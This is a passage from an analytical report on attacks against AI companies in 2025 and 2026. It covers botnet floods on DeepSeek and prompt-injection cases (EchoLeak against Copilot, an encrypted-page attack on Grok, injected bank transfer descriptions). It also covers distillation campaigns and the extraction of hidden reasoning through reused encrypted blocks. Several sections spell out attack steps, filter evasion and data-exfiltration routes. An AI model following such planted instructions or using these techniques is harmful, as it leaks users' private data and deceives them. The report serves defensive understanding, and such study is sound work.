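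The two rented out RapperBot, and their best customers used it for extortion, often against gambling businesses in China. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* shows that some copies of the program carried an offer to exempt a network from attack for $5,000 in cryptocurrency. There is no public sign that DeepSeek received such a demand.

XLab was in a good position to recognise RapperBot. In April 2024 it had registered several domain names that the program was designed to contact but that its operators had not yet bought. Infected devices then called XLab's servers, from more than 50,000 addresses at the peak. This makes it credible that RapperBot attacked DeepSeek, but it doesn't show who ordered the attack. A customer could have been in any country, or Foltz might have chosen the target himself, since he also used the botnet for his own benefit.

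Foltz's logs are unlikely to settle the question, because he admitted deleting the records of users and attacks about once a week. The prosecutors' count of 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims starts in April 2025, more than two months after the attack on DeepSeek. China had the most victims, followed by Japan and the United States.

On 21 August 2026 Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026). He faces up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He had not yet entered the plea in court when the news came out. The agreement covers his work on RapperBot from about January 2021 to August 2025, which includes the date of the DeepSeek attack. But DeepSeek's name does not appear in the prosecutors' announcement, in KrebsOnSecurity's detailed account of the complaint, or in Lookout's report on the agreement.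 The victims described in the announcement are a US government network, a social media platform and "many U.S. tech companies".

RapperBot also arrived too late to have caused the registration limit. XLab first saw it attack DeepSeek at about 01:00 on 30 January, two days after the limit took effect. XLab later dated the attack to February in one passage and to the Spring Festival (which began in late January) in another, but both are also after the limit.

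An American helped run one of the botnets that XLab saw, but there is no evidence that the US government or a rival AI company ordered the attack. After RapperBot disrupted Elon Musk's social network X in March 2025, Qi An Xin suggested in Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025) that an attack of that scale might require the support of a large organisation or a state. The Oregon case makes that argument much weaker, because two people ran the botnet. Renting part of Aisuru, an even larger botnet, cost only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Cloudflare.

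### Floods against AI companies since 2025

NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, a summary of the company's report on attacks in 2025, presents DeepSeek as an example of a growing tendency to attack APIs when they are busiest, but one case can't establish a trend. Cloudflare comes closest to providing regular public measurements, though it has reported on AI companies only occasionally and in ways that are hard to compare.

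| Period | What Cloudflare reported about AI companies | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Application-layer attack traffic up by as much as 347% | August 2025, for a sample of leading generative AI services |
| October–December 2025 | Among the main targets of the largest attacks, after telecoms and gaming | Other industries in the same quarter |
| January–June 2026 | No separate figure | – |
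| July–September 2026 | No separate figure | – |

A rise of 347% put traffic at almost four and a half times its August level, but Cloudflare did not publish that level or name the services in its sample. The figure is also the highest spike, so the typical rise was smaller. Cloudflare mentioned a British opinion poll about AI and a legal review from the same month, but offered no evidence that either had prompted the attacks. Across all its customers, application-layer attacks fell by 41% between the second and third quarters.

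In Security Affairs' report, the ranking for late 2025 covers only the largest attacks. CyberInsider applied the same order to the main targets of all of 2025, a much broader claim. Neither version shows how many attacks AI companies received.

The reports from 2026 give only a rough upper limit on AI companies' share of hostile web requests. In the first half of the year, media companies received 14.2% of the hostile requests that Cloudflare blocked, nearly four times the share of the next industry. If Cloudflare counted AI companies as a separate industry, their share was below 4%. But it may have counted them under software or information technology, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

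Cloudflare blocked 208% more network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to its newest report on floods in general, published on 29 October. Hostile web requests, which are more likely to reach a chatbot's login page or its model, came to 14.4 trillion, about 3% below the quarterly average for the first half of the year. Short attacks of the kind that booter services sell mostly hit software, gambling and information technology companies, some of which may have been AI companies. Botnets descended from Mirai remained common despite the police operations. In August alone Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of their traffic, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it stopped that quarter, and one of their attacks lasted more than two days.

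## Hidden instructions that turn an assistant against its user, 2025 to 2026

Prompt injection requires only text that someone else's assistant will read, whereas flooding DeepSeek required proxies or a botnet. Kumar and colleagues used prompt injection to plant decoy puzzles that wasted computing power. The technique can do more harm when the assistant can open its user's private files or act in the user's name.

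### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it also read the description. The instructions could make it show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

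To answer such a question, the bank's software combines its own instructions, the customer's question and the transaction records into a single input, which the model reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give a user's words more weight than a document's, but training can't guarantee that it always will. Programmers can prevent the same problem in a database by sending the command and the data separately, because the database will then never run the data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix.

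Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would make it much less useful, because people ask assistants to handle a colleague's requests or follow the installation steps on a web page. The same sentence can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who sent it and what the user wants.

### Three conditions for stealing data

An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

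An assistant can leak data through a web address, even without permission to send email. If it adds a password to the end of an address and something then opens that address, the website's owner can read the password in the server's logs. Any assistant that can open web pages or show images from websites may therefore be able to leak data this way.

| Case | Private data | Planted text | Way out |
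|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's emails, files and chats | An email from outside | An image address that the browser opened |
| Grok, 2026 | The user's chats | A web page | A web address that received the data |
| bunq | Bank transactions | The description of a transfer | None needed, since the aim was to deceive the customer |

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Before it answers a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this with one email. The attack had four stages, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim's own account, and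 Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*:

1. The attacker sends an email that covers many everyday office topics, so that Copilot is likely to retrieve it for many different questions. The email addresses its instructions to the human recipient and never mentions an assistant, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
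3. Copilot follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into a web address in the answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The answer presents the address as the location of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Teams service, would fetch material from other addresses. It passed the request, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

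The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to later ask Copilot about something close enough to the email's subject for Copilot to retrieve the email. Anything in the model's input at that moment could leak, including the earlier conversation, retrieved emails, documents and Teams messages, and the names of the user and organisation. The attacker could not choose freely among the company's files, because Copilot retrieved only material that seemed relevant to the question and that the employee was allowed to see.

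Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had done part of the repair by April and finished it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

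Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Microsoft runs the servers and was best placed to check, so the reassurance depends mostly on its word. The only known thefts were Aim's own tests. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they mean that it worked on a commercial product.

The fix closed the routes that Aim had found, but it did not enable Copilot's model to distinguish data from instructions. Microsoft has since recorded and fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let an outsider get information out of Copilot by injecting commands. In August 2026 a further attack made Copilot reveal a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

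### Grok and the encrypted web page

The same month, the security company Adversa published an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key to decrypt them, so a filter that scans the page as plain text finds nothing suspicious. Grok can run code, and when a user asked for a summary of the page, it decrypted and followed the instructions, sending the user's data to an address the attacker controlled. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) says that the attack exposed full chat histories.

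Adversa also uses the term "zero-click" for its attack, but the user has to send Grok to the attacker's page. In EchoLeak, Copilot found the attacker's email by itself, which Ravia had singled out as what set EchoLeak apart from earlier attacks.

Aim kept the details of EchoLeak private until Microsoft had finished the repair, which took about four months. Adversa, by contrast, published its method in August, two months after the warning, while Grok was still leaking data.

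### Demonstrations and attacks on real people

EchoLeak and the attacks on Grok and bunq were demonstrations by researchers, as were many other attacks in 2026. In June the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak credentials, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four successful demonstrations by different teams in ten days of July. One targeted Claude for Chrome, and another planted false material in an assistant's long-term memory.

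In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader. Because these emails came from real attackers, they are better evidence of a criminal threat than laboratory tests, but they do not show whether any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

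People used milder forms of the trick on real targets earlier. Job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to get a better rating from recruiters' software. In early 2025, researchers found academic papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write a favourable report.

There appear to have been no confirmed thefts of data through hidden instructions up to June 2025. Reddy and Gujral knew of no confirmed breach before EchoLeak, and nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak itself. The number since then is unknown and would be hard to count reliably, because a victim who sees only a broken image has no reason to report anything. The provider would have to search its logs for answers containing unusual addresses, then work out which document had put them there.

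### How often the attacks work

Anthropic publishes prompt injection test results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table's figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Mythos Preview come from the results summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026).

| Claude model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
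| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
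| Fable 5 | The same | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the setting. A model that operates a screen has to interpret whatever appears there, including text written by strangers, while the coding test was tightly constrained. Repeated attempts also helped the attackers, but less than they would have if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). The attackers needed up to 200, so attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

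The coding tests of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 may have used different attacks, so their results don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable, and it shows a fivefold improvement. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside evaluator. This is better evidence than a developer's own test. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and has since released two successors, starting with version 5.1 in September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). None of these figures applies to other companies' models.

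A public experiment with Opus 4.6 had a more encouraging result. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to email an assistant called Fiu and extract the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded. If the emails had been independent trials, the chance of success per email would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 6,000, by the rule of three).

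But the emails were far from independent tests. After about 500 of them, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also became more suspicious of an email when it had just read several obvious attacks in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. A criminal would instead send one careful message to an assistant that had no reason to expect it. The attackers also had little feedback to learn from, because Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails.

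The participants did disrupt the service. Processing their emails cost more than $500, or about 8 cents per email, and Google suspended Fiu's email account for three days because the activity looked like fraud.

### Limiting what an assistant may do

An attack with a low success rate can still succeed many times if it reaches enough agents. If the 0.41% rate held for a planted web page that 10,000 agents visited, about 41 of them would follow the attacker's instructions. The other 9,959 attempts would take the attacker almost no effort. Better filters reduce the number of successes, while limiting an agent's permissions reduces what the attacker gains from each one, even if the trick is new.

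An old rule of computer security, called least privilege, gives each program only the access its task requires. Ravia argues that EchoLeak broke this rule because it let an email from outside the company use data from inside it. Copilot was allowed to read the company's files, and it read them on behalf of a sender who was not.

Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text and telling the model never to follow commands in it. This may help, but it still relies on the model to follow that instruction. They also recommend controls that ordinary software can enforce based on where text came from. For example, once an outside email has entered the conversation, the software could block access to confidential files or refuse to load anything from the internet. Either measure removes one of Willison's three conditions. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's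 input, though its answers may then miss something relevant.

Permission limits can also fail. EchoLeak got around a list of approved image sites by using an approved service that would contact other sites. A company therefore has to check what outsiders can make each approved service do. It also has to protect the access tokens that connect an assistant to its files, because a thief who steals them from a supplier can reach the files without hidden instructions.

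Some jobs require all three conditions at once. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read strangers' messages, look up private records and send replies. The company can split the job so that the model that reads the messages cannot access the records and can pass on only a customer number and a category of request. It can also have a person approve each reply. That works only if the person can see exactly what will be sent and to whom, and people who approve dozens of routine replies a day may stop checking them.

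The attack on bunq's customers worked through the assistant's answer alone, so blocking every route by which data could leave would not have protected them. The bank would instead have to restrict what the assistant can display, for instance by removing links from its answers and showing a transfer's description as a quotation from the sender.

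## Copying a model through its own service, 2024 to 2026

A company that wants to copy a rival's model by distillation can begin as an ordinary customer. In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher.

### How answers train another model

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, and in distillation that text comes from the teacher. Given a question, the student assigns a probability to each token that could start the answer. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 10% gives a penalty of 2.3 (−ln 0.1), and 50% gives 0.7. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next token. After enough answers, the student responds much as the teacher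 would, even to questions nobody asked the teacher.

The copier's choice of questions determines what the student model learns. Training on answers to ten thousand programming tasks will improve its programming but do little for its French. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the result also depends on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power it has for training.

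Copiers can also use a teacher to write practice problems, remove errors from training data or grade the student's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading is useful in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem several times and training makes its best-scoring attempts more likely. Only a very capable model can judge whether a student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language, though almost any model can check a sum. If the copier asks only for grades, the student can improve without picking up the teacher's wording.

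### Why hidden reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. A student model given only the answer, 467, can memorise it without learning the method. The teacher model's reasoning includes the method. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but 66 numbers are multiples of both, so the total is 333 + 200 − 66. On harder problems, the reasoning also includes failed attempts and corrections that the final answer omits.

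Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore show customers at most a summary of the reasoning. Even a reconstruction of the hidden reasoning helps someone copy a model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another team put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a separate model to guess the hidden reasoning from the visible answers and summaries. A small student model trained on the answers alone solved 68.4% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Adding the guessed reasoning to its training data raised this to 76.0%, or 38 more problems.

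OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test on one of the company's most capable models. OpenAI had the model work on programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the reasoning and the other on the full text. It then gave both a short round of reinforcement learning. The table gives their percentage scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill, as published in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

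| Test | Room for reasoning | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |

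Training on full reasoning helped considerably when the student model had a large token budget. With only 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the one trained on full reasoning had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. The experiment used one student model and one training procedure. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, said it would test others. Students trained on summaries also reached respectable scores, so hiding the full reasoning reduces what a copier gains but does not eliminate it.

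### How this differs from stealing the weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an API can occasionally reveal some of a model's weights. In its final layer, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a table of weights, **W**, to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually far larger than the internal list, perhaps 50,000 tokens compared with 2,000 numbers. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 2,000 patterns.

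Someone who collects more than 2,000 sets of scores can count the patterns in them to find *h*, which companies often keep secret. The patterns also reveal the table **W**, except that its columns may be mixed together in a way that can't be undone from the scores. Real services did not show all the scores, so the researchers first had to rebuild them from the few probabilities that customers could see. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models. The method could not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. It explains why OWASP advises companies to withhold token probabilities.

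A thief who copies all the weights gets the exact model and can run it the same day, but first has to break into the company or bribe someone inside. A distiller gets an approximation, limited to the skills it asked about, and still has to pay for training, but it doesn't need to take the weights from the owner's servers. CNAS points out that companies' defences around their weights, such as programmes to catch disloyal staff, do nothing to stop distillation.

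### The three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million questions and answers with the model. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
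| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | Identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods across accounts, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

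Metadata is information that accompanies a request, such as the sender's internet address or the software used. It is the main evidence of who was responsible, because shared payments and timing can show that one group controlled many accounts but not who the group was. MiniMax's product plans are weaker evidence, since any competitor might be working on the same features at the same time. Anthropic also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish the metadata or name those companies, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement.

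DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some of them, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces training material that resembles hidden reasoning without requiring access to it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which was useful for reinforcement learning. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

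Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier would switch that quickly because it wants answers from the best model available, whereas a customer with a working product would usually test the new model first.

Other American companies reported similar activity. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini but did not say who was responsible. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", according to the law and policy site Just Security. OpenAI's account supports Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, though both companies compete with DeepSeek.

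### Why limits on each account missed them

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. The lowest tier in Anthropic's current price list allows 4,000 requests a minute, so an account could send 670 in about ten seconds without breaking the limit. An honest programmer whose coding agent calls the model hundreds of times per task could reach that number in a day.

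The token limits would not have helped much either. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whose estimate CNAS cites, put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 6 to 17 million per account. Even if all of them had been output, an account could have produced its share in one to three hours at today's lowest limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, and the copiers had far longer than that.

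The number of exchanges per account also varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each, five times the overall average. But even 3,400 exchanges is modest for a business customer, and a limit strict enough to stop such an account would make the API useless to many paying companies.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the copiers bought access through resellers that ran many accounts at once. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This helped disguise the campaign and meant that an account's owner, its user and the company collecting the answers could all be different parties.

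### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure seven months later concerned hidden reasoning directly. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, somebody had found a way to make its models reveal reasoning that the company meant to keep secret. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, gives the following dates:

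| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | OpenAI's first sign of low-level activity |
| 24–25 July | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users |
| 28 July | The group of suspicious users passes 15,000, and OpenAI stops the operation |
| 30 September | OpenAI makes the campaign public |

The average user sent no more than four requests in the busiest two days, so per-account limits, which could barely detect the copying of Claude, could not have detected this activity. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

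The flaw was in how the service carried its reasoning from one message to the next. After each answer, OpenAI sent the hidden reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software returned it with the next message, so the model could continue where it had stopped and OpenAI didn't have to store it. Customers couldn't read the encrypted text, but the service would also accept it in a different conversation, where the operators got a model to write it out in plain language. They could do this without breaking the encryption or entering a database, because the model had to be able to read the reasoning in order to use it.

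OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up process, expanded its monitoring and blocked the reuse of encrypted reasoning in other conversations. Its later GPT-6.2 models tie the reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it. If anyone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older and less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

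OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it did not know whether all the activity was related. As Johnson noted, it published no technical evidence for this, whereas Anthropic had described the kinds of records it relied on. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution fits Anthropic's account of Moonshot's interest in Claude's reasoning, and the White House had accused Moonshot of covert distillation in July, according to Lawfare. This consistency makes OpenAI's accusation easier to believe but does not make it independent evidence.

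### The "Stolen Thoughts" paper

The best outside evidence about the flaw comes from a paper by Panfilov and colleagues, published in August 2026 and known as "Stolen Thoughts". They tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and found that encrypted reasoning could cross between conversations, between users and often between models at all three. In many cases a weaker model would write out a stronger model's reasoning when the stronger model would have refused to do so. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, since none of the other Claude models they tested could read its reasoning.

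Because the researchers had no original text to check the extracted text against, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens on the provider's bill for 120 programming problems. The two usually agreed closely, although a matching length does not prove that every word is correct.

Their work with other people's reasoning gives a more convincing check. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, including encrypted blocks that they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found live secrets, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users. Of 704 private items from those users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, and others from text that the user deleted before publishing. Secrets often ended up in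 the reasoning when a user asked the model to clean up a project, because the model would list the passwords it had to remove.

These results confirm that the flaw affected several companies and that outsiders could exploit it cheaply. Panfilov and colleagues put the cost of decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning at about $720. By August the companies had made changes and the same attacks no longer worked.

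The paper also weakens OpenAI's description of the method as "novel". The cryptographer Matthew Green had published the underlying weakness on 29 May, a month before the first activity OpenAI saw, and had reported it to the providers. Green says they did not acknowledge any security implications. Making a model transcribe the reasoning was a further step, but the public warning gave many people enough information to attempt it, so use of the method is poor evidence of who was behind the campaign.

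The researchers found suggestive evidence that Moonshot had used stolen reasoning. They gave Kimi K3 the first few words of Claude's reasoning on a problem and let it continue. Its style moved towards Claude's, and in some cases its visible answer was almost identical to Claude's. But language models tend to continue in whatever style they are given, so the result is evidence only if K3 reacted more strongly than a model with no exposure to Claude would. Even a strong reaction could come from training on Claude's visible answers, many of which are public. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told the technology site The Stack that "there's no proof" and that they had only observed behaviour consistent with distillation. The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* reports that the paper also implicated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese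 company Z.ai.

### Finding accounts that work together

To stop distillation, a provider has to recognise that many accounts belong to one campaign. CNAS sorts the clues into four groups. The table lists them with examples from Anthropic's report.

| Clue | What looks suspicious | How a copier hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the requests | Thousands of variations on one task that is useful for training | It can mix in other requests, but the provider still sees the text |
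| Identity | Shared payment methods, false details | Accounts bought from others |
| Network | An address that doesn't match the account's stated location | Proxies in many countries |
| Behaviour | Accounts that act in step or all switch to a new model | Small amounts of traffic from each account |

Each clue is weak on its own. Two accounts may share a credit card because they belong to one family, and thousands of people ask for help with similar code. But if 500 accounts share a few cards, send versions of the same prompt and switch models on the same afternoon, an innocent explanation is unlikely. Anthropic's software looks for such combinations, and OpenAI now removes whole groups of linked accounts. OpenAI closes several thousand to several tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞, and the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026.

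Copying can continue even when a provider closes many accounts. Just Security reported that after Anthropic banned accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours. One Chinese reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. Bans make copying more expensive, and they help most when new accounts are slow or costly to open.

Evidence of copying is also split among several companies, because a copier can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI and through cloud services, and each company sees only its own traffic. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests with the developers of the models it rents out, so Anthropic may see little of how customers use Claude there. American companies also worry that exchanging customer data could break competition or privacy law.

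CNAS suggests that the companies exchange hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can compare codes to check whether they have seen the same text without showing it to each other. But changing one word of the text changes the whole code of an ordinary hash. Anthropic described variations on a prompt, not exact copies, so the companies would need a method that also recognises near matches.

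### Filters, and what they cost honest users

Both companies also try to block individual requests for hidden reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, and separate filters check what customers send and what the model returns. The filters also check the instructions a model passes to outside software, because reasoning could leak there even if the answer contained none.

In OpenAI's own tests, six AI models played the attacker, with only the information an outside customer would have, and changed tactics according to the responses. Their attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the protections it had at its release in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

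OpenAI had stopped the July campaign and fixed the flaw before it released GPT-6 Astra, but the first figure shows that a determined attacker could still extract that model's reasoning more often than not, because other routes remained open. Panfilov and colleagues argue that no form of encryption can solve this completely, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning and someone may always be able to get it to repeat that reasoning.

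Anthropic announced its own filters on 12 October. It said they had cut the reasoning extracted on its systems by a factor of between ten and more than a hundred, and had wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That could still mean almost 1,000 blocked requests in every million, and Anthropic charges for them. OpenAI's November document gives no comparable figure.

Developers also have to change how their software works. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. With OpenAI's newer models, this makes the service discard the reasoning that came after the edited text, so the model has to think again. The customer pays for more tokens and waits longer, and the answer may be worse. OpenAI recommends adding new messages without changing old ones, and it offers a tool that shortens conversations without losing the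 later reasoning.

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to keeping the reasoning secret. Customers pay for the hidden tokens, and a company that lets an agent change files or move money may need to read its reasoning to notice problems. An inaccurate summary is a poor substitute. Panfilov and colleagues found a case in which Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning gave the answer to a competition problem from memory before any working, while the summary showed only an orderly calculation. Hidden reasoning has become valuable to copiers for much the same reason that it is useful to people who supervise the models.

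Identity checks put the burden on new customers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. Copiers had most often used programmes for these groups to open fraudulent accounts. A large company can easily produce registration papers, but a student, or a two-person firm in a country whose documents the provider can't check, may have to wait or go without access. Since November OpenAI has also required companies that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval, though not those that only use a model in their own app.

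In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more troubling defence, which is to alter answers subtly for suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer suspected by mistake can complain about an error message but may never find out that an answer was deliberately made worse, and the more convincing the alteration, the more harm it does to that customer.

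### What the copiers gained

Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS considers this impractical. Outsiders don't have the Chinese companies' base models or their other training data, and training runs on this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the benefit either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which are good subjects for distillation, but that may be because their developers put more of their own effort into these subjects.

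CNAS infers from the amount of material that the benefit was large. It compares Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that even a third of the total is larger by "orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many, so "orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration. Dividing the total equally is also misleading. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it obtained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, which is less than the R1 set, and MiniMax got most of the rest.

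The amount of reasoning copied is an uncertain guide to how much it will improve another model. If all 16,000 requests in OpenAI's two busiest days had succeeded and each had produced 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the total would have been 192 million tokens, or 3% of the R1 set. But the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini used only 10,000 questions and raised the student's score by almost eight points, so a small collection of good reasoning can matter. That student was a small model that had much room to improve, and the same material might do less for a model already close to its teacher.

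CNAS also argues that well-run companies would not spend so much effort on distillation if it were not worthwhile. This is reasonable, but a company might distill because the answers are cheap or because its competitors do it, and still gain only a few months.

### Whether copying is an attack

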